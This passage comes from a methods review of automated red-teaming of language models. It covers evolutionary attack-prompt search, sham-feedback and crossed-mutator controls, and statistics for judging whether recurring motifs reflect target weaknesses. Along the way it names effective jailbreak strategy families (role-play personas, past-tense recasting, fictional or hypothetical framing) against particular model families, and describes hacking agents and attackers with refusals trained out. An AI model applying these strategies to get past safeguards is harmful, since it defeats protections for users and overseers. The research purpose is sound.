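Investigators can apply this by deciding in advance when a motif counts as established in a run, for example when it appears in half of the final prompts. Suppose that happens in 10% of neutral runs. If selection makes no difference, the probability of seeing it in at least one of ten real runs is 65%, so a single case is unremarkable. The probability of seeing it in six or more is about 0.015%. The sample size is ten, even if each run returned thousands of prompts.

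Runs that start from the same 50 seeds aren't fully independent. If the lighthouse happens to appear with the effective framing in those seeds, it can spread with that framing in every run. Drawing new seeds for each run reduces this risk, as does recombining prompts, which can separate the two motifs. Finding out whether the lighthouse itself has any effect still requires removing it from finished prompts and testing them again.

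### Three attackers that narrowed while improving

In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava tracked how attacks narrowed across three training runs. Each run began with Qwen2.5 14B as the attacker and Microsoft's smaller Phi-4-mini as the defender. The attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests, and a classifier judged whether each attack succeeded. The attacker earned a reward of 1 for each success and 0 otherwise, with a weak penalty for diverging from its starting model. After every two attacker updates, the defender trained to refuse attacks that had worked.

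Tava measured diversity by having each attacker write eight attacks for each of 26 other requests. Software converted each attack into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and diversity was the average distance between attacks on the same request. After 24 updates, the three attackers retained 63%, 61% and 63% of the untrained attacker's diversity. Over the same period, first-attempt success against the untrained defender rose from 4% to 85% in one run, and from zero to 58% and 77% in the others.

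Some of the lost diversity may be due to attacks getting longer. By the end, attacks in the three runs were 1.2 to 2.1 times as long as at the start, and even before training, longer attacks on the same request tended to be closer in meaning. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, the attackers retained 71%, 68% and 72% of their diversity. The measured loss also depends on when a run stops, because diversity in two runs rose to 141% and 166% of its initial level before falling. Tava decided when to stop after seeing intermediate results, which makes the final figures look somewhat more certain than they are.

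The kinds of successful attack changed as well. Requests framed as fiction or as hypothetical cases made up 14% of successes in the first three updates and 63% in the last three. Requests for the content in another format, such as a list or a translation, fell from 53% to 16%. These figures pool three runs that differed widely, although all three started with the same attacker, defender and judge. At the final update, hypothetical framing accounted for 79%, 63% and 32% of successes in the three runs.

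The experiment can't show why the attackers narrowed. Selection could have had a large effect, since the penalty strength was only 0.005. Taken at face value, the reinforcement-learning formula implies that a success rate just 1.5 percentage points higher would eventually overcome a 20 to 1 disadvantage. But 24 updates probably left the attackers far from the formula's ideal solution, and Tava had no comparison group with a fixed defender or a different training method. Tava also mentions that the classifier may prefer some strategies. The percentages for each strategy count only successes, so they don't show whether hypothetical framing worked better or the attacker tried it more often.

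### Why counts of successes make poor rankings

The same ambiguity affects a ranking that looks like a list of weaknesses. *REPRO* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) ran an evolutionary search against 36 models and listed the five most effective strategies for each of 11 model families. A role-play persona ranked first for GPT models, and recasting requests in the past tense ranked first for Gemini. The paper describes the strategies as ranked by success rate in one place and by number of successful offspring in another, and Alotaibi and Ahmed did not keep the raw counts.

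The difference matters because

number of successes = number of attempts × success rate.

A strategy tried 1,000 times with a 10% success rate produces 100 successes. One tried 100 times with a 60% success rate produces only 60, so it ranks lower by number of successes despite having six times the success rate.

REPRO's design makes it likely that some strategies will be tried more often than others. It chooses strategies by a score that gives 40% weight to past success, 40% to relevance to the latest failures and 20% to a bonus for strategies it has rarely tried. By default, only the eight highest-scoring strategies appear in the mutator's instructions. A new strategy starts with an estimated success rate of one half. One success raises this to two thirds and one failure lowers it to one third, so early luck can affect how often the search uses the strategy later.

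The relevance term can also make two model families' rankings differ even if both families are equally vulnerable to every strategy. REPRO sorts refusals into six types and assigns preferred strategies to each. If one family tends to refuse on ethical grounds and the other by changing the subject, the search will try different strategies on them.

The search also stops working on a request once the judge accepts an answer. A strategy tried early is therefore credited with the success, and others that might have worked as well are never tried on that request. In more than half of the 211 searches with detailed records, the initial population already contained a success, so rankings based on later offspring presumably reflect mostly the harder requests.

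The tests on the 36 models are also not independent, because REPRO carries its strategy statistics from one run to the next and can fill up to 8 of the 24 initial places with attacks that worked before. A strategy that did well against early targets therefore gets more chances against later ones. Alotaibi and Ahmed acknowledge this. They present the rankings as descriptions of what their optimiser favoured and do not claim that the rankings explain differences in safety training.

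One of Alotaibi and Ahmed's own experiments suggests a fairer way to compare strategies. When they chose strategies uniformly at random instead of by weight, success fell from 100% to 88% of 50 requests on GPT-4o mini, and from 98% to 90% on Llama 3.3 70B. But random choice is better for measuring the strategies, because each should get roughly the same number of attempts. They don't report a ranking from that version. Even without random choice, recording every attempt as well as every success would let readers calculate success rates, though strategies tried mainly on difficult requests would still look worse than they are.

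### When enrichment misleads

Enrichment is unreliable for motifs that are rare in neutral runs because it divides by a small number. Suppose a motif appears in 20 of 400 independent real runs and in one of 400 neutral ones, for a calculated enrichment of 20. A single appearance is compatible with a true average of anywhere from about 0.03 to 5.6 per 400 runs, so the real enrichment could be below 4 or in the hundreds. If the motif never appeared in the neutral runs, the ratio would be undefined. Similarly, in Tava's data, none of the 20 successes from the untrained attackers used hypothetical framing, so the increase in its share of successes can't be expressed as a ratio. More neutral runs would narrow the range and take little compute.

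Very common motifs have the opposite problem. If role play appears in 60% of neutral prompts, its enrichment can't exceed 1.67, even if selection removes every prompt that lacks role play. Comparing odds avoids this ceiling. When role play rises from 60% to 95% of prompts, its enrichment is only 1.6, but its odds rise from 1.5 to 19, nearly a 13-fold increase, so both figures are worth reporting.

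Errors by the judge affect enrichment directly, because *w*(*x*) is the rate at which the judge reports success. Motif A truly succeeds 30% of the time. If the judge also passes three in seven of A's harmless answers, A's apparent success rate rises to 60%, the same as B's. Both motifs then have an enrichment of 1, and A keeps its 20 to 1 lead indefinitely. If the judge passed even more of A's harmless answers, A would have the higher enrichment despite being the weaker attack, and repeating the search with the same judge would reproduce the mistake.

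Mutators that receive earlier scores or successful prompts cause a subtler problem, because their proposals change during the search. Suppose two themes succeed equally often and begin at 60% and 40% of the population. If the mutator is given three random successes and copies the more common theme, the leading theme would reach 97% in five generations. The other theme's enrichment would be 0.07, even though it succeeds just as often.

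Nicolicioiu and colleagues studied a related effect in training. In their method, self-distillation, a model learns from a copy of itself that has been shown a successful answer and tends to favour similar ones. In a simple simulation with two equally rewarded groups of actions, ordinary reinforcement learning with a penalty kept both groups. Self-distillation collapsed onto whichever group the starting model slightly favoured, at every penalty strength they tried. This happened because the more common group supplied more of the examples, and learning from them made that group even more common.

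If a neutral run gave such a mutator no examples, this copying would be absent from the run, and its effect on enrichment would be mistaken for selection. Sham feedback solves this only if its examples are as similar to one another as the successes in the real search are. If they are more varied, the mutator has less to copy, and the neutral frequency will still be misleading.

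## Whether the feedback changes what the search finds

Information about the target can affect which prompts the search keeps and, through feedback such as scores, replies or earlier successes, what the mutator writes. If a motif recurs because of how the target responds, removing or falsifying this information should make the motif less common. Investigators can do this by using sham feedback, withholding feedback from the mutator alone, or replacing the search with plain repeated sampling.

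### Three controls and what they isolate

The simplest form of sham feedback shuffles each generation's scores among its prompts, which keeps their average and spread the same. Scores that are only sometimes wrong are not good enough. For a pass-or-fail judge, let ρ₊ be the chance of counting a harmless answer as a failure of the target, and ρ₋ the chance of missing a harmful one. If these errors are random, the average scores of harmful and harmless answers differ by

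*J* = 1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋.

A perfect judge has a *J* of 1. Flipping 40% of its verdicts lowers that to 0.2, which can still be enough to learn from. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) describes a model whose score on a math test rose from 5% to 72% in training with 40% of the rewards flipped, compared with 76% under correct rewards. Sham scores therefore need a *J* of 0. Scores that are always reversed have a *J* of −1 and contain as much information as real ones, so they can show whether a search responds to feedback but can't serve as an uninformative baseline.

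Sham scores can go to the mutator, the selection step or both. When they go to the selection step, the final prompts can still share a motif because they descend from a common ancestor, as in a neutral population. If 8 parents have 8 offspring each and the program keeps 8 of the 64 at random, the whole population will descend from a single starting prompt after about 15 generations on average.

In the withholding control, the mutator receives only the prompt it has to rewrite, while real scores still decide which prompts survive. This separates the effect of selection from the effect of feedback on the mutator's rewrites.

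Repeated sampling removes the search. The mutator writes every prompt independently from the same instructions and seeds, and the judge scores each one. If 1% of such prompts succeed, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one success, so a search that finds its first attack within 300 attempts may have gained nothing from feedback.

| Real search compared with | Motif equally common in both | Motif more common in the real search |
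|---|---|---|
| Sham scores for both mutator and selection | The mutator, its instructions, the seeds or common descent produce it. | The target's behaviour or the judge's preferences favour it. |
| Sham feedback for the mutator, real selection | The mutator makes no use of the information in the feedback. | The mutator adapts its proposals to what it learns. |
| No feedback for the mutator, real selection | Selection among the mutator's ordinary proposals is enough. | Feedback prompts the motif. If sham feedback prompts it equally, the content of the feedback is irrelevant. |
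| Independent samples at equal budget | The mutator writes it readily without any search. | Repeated selection, inheritance or feedback builds it up. |

Investigators should count the motif among all the prompts in each arm, or filter every arm the same way. If they compare only the successful prompts from the real search with all the prompts from a sham run, part of the difference will come from the filter. The controls can't separate the target's effect from the judge's, since every score depends on both. A motif that is equally common under real and sham feedback may still work on the target.

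### Reflecting on errors that never happened

Most of the evidence comes from prompt optimisation, which uses a similar loop to improve a model's performance. The mutator rewrites the instructions for a task, and the score is the target's accuracy.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Good Prompt Optimizers?*, had GPT-4 rewrite instructions for four reasoning and language tasks. GPT-4 received examples the target model had answered wrongly, explained the errors in a "reflection", and then revised the instructions. In the sham version, with Llama 2 70B as the target, the researchers flipped the target's answers and drew the "errors" from the altered set. They still used real scores to choose the five prompts for the next step, so the experiment tested the mutator's use of feedback without changing selection.

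Results were comparable on three tasks. On the fourth, which involved counting objects, flipped answers did slightly worse, though the best scores were close. The reflections were also similar. A common one on the counting task was that the target might fail to count "a" or "an" as one. It made up 20% of the reflections on Llama 2's real errors, 12% on its flipped answers and 23% on the real errors of a different target, GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-4 sometimes made this point even when the instructions already covered it. From the second step on, more than half of all reflections repeated something GPT-4 had already written about an earlier version of the same prompt.

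Ma and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 was making educated guesses from what it already knew about the task. A red-teaming mutator that explains each refusal might do the same, and its explanations would then be poor evidence about the target. The first reflections apparently did add something useful, though the later ones mostly repeated it. When the researchers took prompts from the first two rounds of reflection and searched for better wordings of them, the best results beat those from rewording the original prompts on most tasks.

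### Wrong labels and missing labels

Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, ran a larger test with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as both mutator and target. They used GPQA Diamond (expert-level science questions), Web of Lies (puzzles about who is telling the truth) and Multistep Arithmetic (problems with invented operators). Each run had ten rounds of revision. In each round, the mutator received three training questions with the target's answers and the correct answers.

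For the sham version, the researchers replaced the correct answers with the next option on the list in GPQA, a random answer in Web of Lies, and a number within 10 of the true one in Multistep Arithmetic. Another version left out the correct answers. The mutator either revised the prompt in a single step or criticized and revised it in three steps.

The researchers ran each configuration 30 times without validation, so every revision replaced the previous prompt. They also ran each one 5 times with validation. In those runs, the mutator wrote three revisions per round, and the program tested them on 50 other questions and kept the best one if it improved on the current prompt.

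Wrong labels caused no significant loss of accuracy in any of 12 comparisons. The smallest p-value was 0.198, above the threshold of 0.0125. Missing labels reduced accuracy on Web of Lies in the runs without validation, under both revision methods (p = 0.002 and p < 0.001), but had no significant effect on the other two datasets.

The validated results are much weaker evidence than the others. If wrong labels caused a large loss (0.8 standard deviations), each comparison had a 79% chance of detecting it without validation but only a 12% chance with it. The validated runs are also the closest to evolutionary search, because only they select prompts by score. Melcer and colleagues left evolutionary methods out of their study. The main finding therefore applies to search that keeps every change the mutator makes.

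One exploratory test corrupted the selection step as well. Among validated runs with wrong training labels, it compared those that selected prompts using correct answers with those that used wrong ones. Wrong answers lowered accuracy on Multistep Arithmetic under the three-step method (p = 0.024) but not significantly in the other five comparisons. With five runs per configuration, this is only a hint that real scores matter more for selection than for mutation.

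Feedback also helped in ways that had little to do with the labels. Asking the mutator only to rephrase the prompt did not measurably improve accuracy. Asking it to improve the prompt, without feedback, raised accuracy on GPQA and Multistep Arithmetic. Three-step revision with feedback did better still on Multistep Arithmetic, and on Web of Lies when there was no validation. Melcer and colleagues think that feedback mostly leads to general advice, such as reasoning step by step or not concluding "unknown" too soon. A mutator can get such advice from the questions and the target's answers even if the labels are wrong.

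One of their most successful prompts came from false feedback. The right answer to some Web of Lies puzzles is "unknown", but a critic model wrongly required definite answers. The mutator then wrote an instruction saying that these puzzles always have a definite answer. The false instruction raised accuracy because the target's "unknown" answers were usually wrong. An attack search could likewise find a motif through a mistaken explanation of the target's refusals, and the motif might still work.

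### Independent sampling at the same cost

In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) tested whether systems that evolve computer programs outperform plain sampling. They compared one such system, ShinkaEvolve, with two simpler methods on nine mathematical problems. Independent sampling asked a model for about 2,000 separate programs and kept the best. Conditioned sampling produced programs in generations of 20. After the first generation, each request included three programs chosen at random from those that had run successfully in the previous generation, along with their scores. Neither sampling method favoured high-scoring programs before the final choice. All three methods had a budget of $20 per problem and used Google's Gemini 2.5 models.

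Independent sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on two of the nine problems, tied on two and lost on five. Conditioned sampling beat it on four, tied on two and lost on three. Some of ShinkaEvolve's wins were by tiny margins. In circle packing, where the aim is to fit 26 circles into a square with the largest possible total radius, it reached 2.63598 against 2.63590 for conditioned sampling. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem because of the cost, so another set of runs could change the counts.

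Expert hints in the instructions may also have made a difference. ShinkaEvolve found the best known packing in three runs out of three with its default prompt, which contains advice on circle packing, and in one run out of three with a minimal prompt. Six runs are too few to be sure, since a gap at least this large in the same direction would appear by chance one time in five if the hints had no effect. But hints could easily make one search method look better than another. Listing role play and fictional framing in an attack search's instructions gives similar hints, so a sampling baseline needs the same list. Even then, the comparison may not be completely fair. Both sampling methods did worse with ShinkaEvolve's hints than without them, perhaps because its developers had written the hints to correct ShinkaEvolve's own mistakes.

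Another experiment searched for agent scaffolds, programs that arrange several model calls to solve a problem. The searches scored each scaffold on 30 competition math questions, asked three times each. When Gideoni and colleagues retested the winning scaffolds on the same questions with ten repetitions, the scores fell, because the searches had partly selected for luck. On newer questions, ShinkaEvolve's scaffold had a 49% chance of beating the one from independent sampling. All the original winners did worse than asking the model several times and taking the most common answer.

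Gideoni and colleagues also use a formula that makes repeated sampling cheap to compare with a search. If *c* of *n* independent samples succeed, the estimated chance that a smaller sample of *k* contains at least one success is

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. For example, if 10 of 2,000 independent prompts succeed, 500 prompts would include a success about 94% of the time. One large sample thus provides a baseline for every smaller budget.

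### Training on random rewards

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a more extreme test, in which models were trained with reinforcement learning to solve math problems but rewarded at random. Accuracy on the MATH-500 test still rose by 21.4 percentage points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics. It rose by 29.1 points with correct rewards and by 24.1 when only wrong answers were rewarded. Random rewards and rewards for wrong answers often did nothing for Llama and OLMo models, or made them worse.

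Python code became more common in the model's answers, much like a motif taking over a prompt search. Before training, 65% of the answers contained code, although the model could not run any. After training on random or otherwise spurious rewards, the share was around 90% or higher. The odds of an answer containing code therefore rose almost fivefold without any reward for using it.

Before training, answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, while those without code were right 28.0% of the time. If both rates had stayed the same, switching every answer to code would have added 11.5 points, only about half of the improvement under random rewards.

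Ideal training should have changed nothing, because it keeps answers with equal average rewards in their original proportions. In a 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues attribute the change to clipping, a rule that limits how much each update can raise a word's probability. If the limit is 20%, a word with a probability of 50% can rise by ten percentage points, but one at 1% can rise by only 0.2 points. Behaviour that was already common may therefore become more common.

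Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute this explanation for the gains in accuracy. They calculate an upper limit on the effect of clipping under random rewards and conclude that clipping provides no meaningful learning signal. In their account, it makes a model's answers more predictable, but that alone doesn't make them more accurate. They also found gains in Llama and QwQ models, so the effect isn't confined to Qwen's math models. They cite Oertell and colleagues, who found no consistent improvement from random rewards and blame details of the algorithms and evaluations.

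Memorisation is another possible explanation. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) trained the same Qwen model on newly generated arithmetic problems, which it could not have seen. Correct rewards produced steady progress, while random ones produced little or unstable improvement. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that uninformative rewards push Qwen models towards recalling stored answers. Shao and colleagues' results partly fit this, since correct rewards had a clear advantage on a competition held after the models' training data ended. Memorisation does not easily explain every case, though. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that spurious rewards helped a Llama model on two types of logic puzzle but not on the others.

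The starting model and its instructions also matter. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes two models that changed by different amounts when trained on identical answers with random rewards. In another experiment from the paper, the training inputs were random strings of text, and the outcome depended strongly on whether they came with an instruction to solve a math problem. Gupta and Joshi, who reviewed 58 studies, treat the cause of the gains as an open question.

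The dispute is mainly about accuracy. The explanations based on clipping agree that training can concentrate a model's output even when the rewards carry no information, which is what matters for motifs. A base rate measured before training is therefore not a sufficient baseline for an attacker trained by reinforcement learning. Even if Perez and colleagues had reported how often their attacker wrote "invisible" before training, they would also have needed a run with random scores to measure how much the training itself amplified the word. Their algorithm differed from Shao and colleagues', so the effect could have been larger or smaller.

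### Where feedback clearly helped

In some experiments, though, the search did better with feedback. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, gave the mutator a list of earlier instructions with their scores and asked for better ones, eight at a time. On a set of school math problems, the search found an instruction with 76.3% test accuracy at its fifth step, after at most 40 proposals. When the same mutator wrote 50 instructions at once, the best was still the starting instruction, at 60.8%. On questions about sports, the search reached 84.5% within 32 proposals, compared with 80.0% for the best of 50.

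Yang and colleagues also tried hiding the scores from the mutator, and the results got worse. The list still ran from worst to best, so the mutator had the ranking. Withholding that too might have had a larger effect. However, Ma and colleagues found that simply rewording the best prompts generally outperformed this method when both used the same starting prompts and selection rule.

Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs*, compared independent prompting with evolution more carefully, giving each method ten runs of 64 proposals. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote programs that divide a mobile network's capacity among several services. The scoring scale runs from 0% for a simple baseline to 100% for a policy with perfect knowledge of the channel. On new test data, independent prompting averaged 16.3% and evolution from scratch 32.1%. The runs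 varied a lot, and the difference is only about 2.1 standard errors. Starting evolution from an existing program raised the average further, to between 42% and 68% depending on the program.

This experiment can't show whether selection or feedback was responsible. The evolutionary version selected the best programs as parents and gave the mutator their scores and a summary of their performance, while independent prompting did neither. A version with selection but no feedback for the mutator would have separated the two effects.

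Gideoni and colleagues found that in machine-learning competitions, an evolutionary system called AIDE beat independent sampling on eight of ten tasks, but conditioned sampling matched or beat AIDE on six. Programs written without feedback almost never ran because the task descriptions left out details of the data, so the researchers had to let both sampling methods use error messages to fix their programs.

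Feedback may help mainly when it contains something the mutator could not have guessed, which would make the results easier to reconcile. GPT-4 could guess why a model might miscount objects, so false errors did little harm. Claude Haiku could not have known exactly how channel quality affected capacity in the network simulation, because the task prompt didn't give the formula. None of the studies tested this explanation directly.

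### What carries over to attack search

The mutators in these experiments are the same kind of model that writes attack prompts, so repeated advice or sensitivity to hints could easily appear in red teaming too. A mutator would probably produce role-play attacks even without feedback, since descriptions of them are common in its training data. If feedback matters, replacing it with sham feedback should make motifs that exploit something peculiar to one target rarer, while leaving familiar motifs about as common as before.

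No one appears to have published that test on an attack search. The closest result comes from REPRO, where success fell only modestly when Alotaibi and Ahmed chose attack strategies at random. Using feedback to choose strategies helped, but it wasn't necessary for most requests. Other parts of the search still used real scores, and the researchers did not report whether the strategies in the successful prompts changed.

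The optimisation studies also mostly measured accuracy, which is a poor substitute for counting motifs because two searches can perform equally well with quite different prompts. Sham feedback could also leave a motif's frequency unchanged while making the prompts around it much less effective. An attack study would therefore need to report both the success rate and the motif's frequency in each arm.

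Sham feedback is also harder to construct for attacks. In the experiments with wrong labels, the mutator still received real questions and the target's real answers. If an attack mutator receives a high score next to an obvious refusal, it may ignore the score and learn from the refusal. The sham version therefore has to replace the reply too. Using the same target's replies to other prompts would still reveal how it usually refuses, so the replacements should come from another source, such as replies written in advance. Rankings, explanations from the judge and examples of earlier successes also have to be replaced.

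The budget also needs a definition. At $20 per problem, Gideoni and colleagues could afford 2,000 independent programs but only 1,200 from conditioned sampling, because its requests were longer. In red teaming, most of the money might go to calls to the mutator, the target or the judge. Matching the number of prompts sent to the target makes the most sense for motifs, because it gives each method the same number of chances to find a failure.

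Each run still counts as only one observation. Suppose a motif takes over in six of ten real runs and two of ten sham runs. If feedback made no difference, a gap at least that large in the same direction would occur about 8% of the time. With 30 runs per arm and the same proportions, such a gap would occur less than 1% of the time. Five runs per arm, as in Melcer and colleagues' validated condition, would rarely be enough to tell whether feedback matters.

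## What changes when the mutator or its raw material is replaced

Neutral runs and sham feedback test one mutator at a time. Investigators can also have a different model write the prompts and see whether the motif remains. If lighthouses keep appearing because the first model tends to write about them, they should become rare with the new one. If they appear because of how the target responds, they should still appear with the new mutator, though they might disappear with a different target.

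### Crossing mutators with targets

In a crossed design, every mutator searches against every target, with several independent runs for each pairing. The judge, seeds, selection rule and number of prompts stay the same. So do the instructions, because wording alone had large effects in *Mutation Without Variation*. Investigators record the motif's frequency *y* among the final prompts of each run and split it into parts:

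*y*ₘₜᵣ = μ + *M*ₘ + *T*ₜ + (*MT*)ₘₜ + *e*ₘₜᵣ.

μ is the average over all runs. *M*ₘ is how far the average for mutator *m* lies above or below μ, and *T*ₜ is the same for target *t*. The interaction, (*MT*)ₘₜ, is the effect specific to one pairing of mutator and target. The residual, *e*ₘₜᵣ, is the difference between run *r* and the average of its pairing. Summing the squares of each part over all runs gives its share of the total variation.

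This table uses invented numbers for two mutators (A and B) and two targets (1 and 2), with ten runs per pairing and a typical spread of 15 percentage points between runs of the same pairing.

| Motif | A on 1 | A on 2 | B on 1 | B on 2 | Mutator share | Target share | Interaction share | Residual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighthouse setting | 60% | 56% | 12% | 8% | 74% | <1% | 0% | 26% |
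| Request for a translation | 48% | 8% | 52% | 12% | <1% | 66% | 0% | 33% |
| Claim to be a nurse | 60% | 20% | 6% | 1% | 45% | 17% | 10% | 27% |

The lighthouse appears in 34% of prompts overall. Its rate is 24 points above that average in mutator A's runs and 2 points above it in target 1's runs. These effects add up to the 60% observed for A on target 1, so there is no sign of an interaction. The lighthouse depends mainly on the mutator, since it nearly disappears when B replaces A and hardly changes when the target is replaced. The translation request depends on the target, since both mutators end up with it on target 1 and neither does on target 2. This suggests that it comes from something about target 1 or about how the judge scores target 1's answers.

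The claim to be a nurse is harder to interpret. Changing the target makes a difference of 40 percentage points for mutator A and only 5 for B, but the target could still have the same effect on both. Suppose that without selection, A makes this claim in 20% of its prompts and B in 1%, and that selection on target 1 multiplies the odds by six for each. A's rate rises to 60% and B's to about 6%. The interaction between mutator and target then comes from measuring the effect in percentage points. Because selection multiplies frequencies, log odds are usually the better scale.

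A crossed design detects only differences between mutators or between targets. If both targets were equally vulnerable to the lighthouse motif, its target share would still be close to zero, so a small target share doesn't prove that a motif is harmless. Similarly, a habit common to all the mutators adds nothing to the mutator share. If a motif appears in 60% of the prompts in every pairing, the mutators may share a habit, the targets may share a weakness, or both. Investigators therefore still need a neutral run for each mutator, and replay to test whether the motif works.

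These experiments also need repeated runs, because the descendants of one prompt can take over a whole population. An average of 60% may come from six runs in which every prompt has the motif and four in which none does, and ten such runs give an average that is accurate only to within about 30 points. More runs can't make up for having few mutators. If only two models wrote the prompts, there is weak support for claiming that a motif appears "whichever model writes the prompts". Four mutators, four targets and ten runs per pairing would take 160 searches, or 320,000 scored prompts at 2,000 per search.

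### Crossed experiments on failure rates

The crossed experiments published so far appear to measure how often targets fail rather than which motifs recur, but they still show how such results can mislead.

In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) tested a safety-scoring tool on eight Norwegian scenarios. In each, an auditor model played the user, a target replied and a judge graded the conversation, with ten runs for every combination of models. Partial eta squared was 0.52 for the target, 0.28 for the auditor and 0.25 for the judge. This measure divides the variation due to one factor by the sum of that variation and the residual, so the figures need not add up to 1.

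Gautam and colleagues found similar results when they analysed the safe targets separately from the versions that no longer refused harmful requests, so mixing the two kinds does not seem to explain why the target mattered. A greater problem is that their calculation had no terms for interactions between auditor and target, even though an interaction was clearly present. Their strongest auditor drove nearly all the safe targets to low scores, leaving little difference between them. A mutator that breaks every target could hide target-specific motifs in the same way.

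The calculation counts any interaction it leaves out as residual. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) analyzed about 60,000 safety test results and found that the interaction between model and benchmark explained slightly more variation than the model did (1.9% against 1.5%), so a model's safety ranking depended on the benchmark.

*CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes an adaptive red-teaming system in which earlier verdicts influence later prompts. Seven models took turns as prompt writer and judge, with Kimi as the target throughout. Across the 49 runs, the choice of writer explained 73.9% of the variation in failure rates and the choice of judge 5.6%. The other 20.5% could be interaction between writer and judge or noise, because each pairing had only one run.

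One model largely produced that result. GPT's prompts drew failures 57.8% of the time on average, while the other six writers averaged between 12.7% and 25.8%. If we leave out GPT as a writer and repeat the calculation on the published rates, the writer explains about 40% of the variation, the judge 22%, and interaction and noise together 38%. Adding or removing a single model can change these shares.

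### Different attacks, similar success

Changing the mutator can change what a search tries without changing how often it succeeds. The clearest evidence comes from hacking agents, which are language models that use software tools to break into computer systems. In *CyBiasBench*, Lim, Ju and colleagues (2026) ran 630 sessions in which five such agents attacked three web applications inside an isolated test network. The study measured what each agent tried separately from what worked, although it did not involve prompt evolution and the targets were not language models.

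In 180 of the sessions, the agents chose their own attacks. Each agent faced each application three times under each of four versions of the instructions. A program sorted the agents' web requests into ten types of attack. The agents differed strongly in how many types they tried (effect size 0.56, where 0 means no difference between agents), how evenly they spread their attempts (0.43) and how much they relied on a single type (0.27). They differed little in success rate (0.05).

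Gemini, for example, tried about three types of attack per session and used one of them in two thirds of its attempts. Claude tried nearly eight and used its most common one in a third of its attempts. Yet their average success rates were almost the same, 31.7% for Gemini and 32.4% for Claude. A classifier could identify the agent from its choice of attacks 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

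The other 450 sessions tested steering by naming one type of attack to prioritise in the instructions. Agents complied more when they had already used that type often (rank correlation 0.53), but how well it had worked for them made no clear difference. With steering, average success fell for all five agents, by 0.8 to 13.6 percentage points. Some decline is unsurprising, because the researchers requested all ten types equally often, including some that had little chance of working on a given application.

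If mutators behave like these agents, a study that swaps mutators and compares only success rates would miss the change in motifs. The steering results also suggest that telling a mutator to avoid a motif is a poor substitute for replacing the mutator, since its habits may persist.

### Attacker strength

The agents in CyBiasBench were all fairly capable. Over a wider range of models, success depends heavily on the attacker. In *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 500 attacker-target pairs with two methods. One keeps revising a single prompt, and the other builds up to the harmful request over a conversation. Each attack had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests. A judge not involved in the attack scored the answers afterwards, and a request counted as a success if any attempt worked.

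An attacker's average success rose almost linearly with its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. For a given target, what mattered was the gap between the attacker's score *a* and the target's score *t*:

δ = logit(*a*) − logit(*t*), where logit(*p*) = log(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

The median relationship across targets was

logit(success rate) = 1.5δ − 0.7.

An attacker as capable as its target would therefore succeed on about 33% of requests. An attacker that scores 62% on the test is about one unit ahead of a target that scores 38%, and would succeed on 69%. If the scores were reversed, it would succeed on 10%. A few early Llama models resisted much stronger attackers than this formula predicts, which Panfilov and colleagues attribute to stronger safeguards.

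These results make any swap of mutators harder to interpret, because the new model may differ in ability as well as in habits. If a motif disappears after a switch to a weaker model, that model may rarely write it, or it may write versions too clumsy to survive selection. Swapping models of similar ability reduces this problem, as does reporting the success rate alongside the motif's frequency. Panfilov and colleagues measured only success, so their 500 pairs can't show whether different attackers found the same motifs.

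The researchers did deal with two other complications. Many models refuse to write attacks, so they first trained this refusal out of them. Otherwise, some of the differences between attackers would have reflected how often they refused. Each attacker also served as the judge during its own search, so changing the attacker changed the judge too. To separate these effects, the researchers kept two attackers fixed and varied the judge. The chance of at least one success in 25 attempts stayed nearly constant, and better judges only improved the choice of a single best prompt. In an evolutionary search, the judge's scores also determine which prompts become parents, so the judge's effect could be larger.

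Using a stronger attacker doesn't necessarily overturn earlier conclusions. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) repeated its experiments with a frontier model in place of an open-weights attacker. All success rates rose, but all the main findings about the instructions held.

### What makes a model a good search operator

General ability explains only part of how well a model performs as a mutator. In *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the same evolutionary search with 15 models on eight tasks, including planning routes, discovering equations and improving ordinary prompts. For each task, all the models started from the same population and produced ten candidates in each of 30 generations. Two runs of each model on each task produced 72,000 candidates in total.

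Models that did well when asked for a solution directly usually did well as mutators too, but some with nearly equal direct scores reached very different final results. The better mutators made frequent small improvements and gradually concentrated on one region of possible solutions. The weaker ones drifted between distant regions, with occasional leaps followed by long periods without progress. The share of offspring that improved on their parents predicted the final result, but the novelty of a model's proposals relative to all earlier ones did not.

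That last result is partly circular, because a search that improves more often will tend to finish higher. Zhang, Chen and colleagues therefore also paired models with similar direct scores and had the one that was worse at refining solutions write some of the offspring in each generation. As that model's share grew, final performance dropped steadily on route planning and bin packing. The drop was smaller and less consistent on prompt improvement, the task closest to red teaming. The researchers acknowledge that the paired models may also have differed in other ways.

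These findings weaken convergence as evidence of a mutator's habits. A mutator that keeps refining its best prompts will return similar prompts even if it has no bias toward their theme. A motif may also disappear with a new mutator because that model drifts away from good prompts before it can refine them. To separate bias from refinement ability, investigators can record how often each mutator's offspring outscore their parents. If two mutators improve prompts equally often and only one produces the motif, poor refinement is unlikely to explain why the other doesn't.

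### Replacing the raw material

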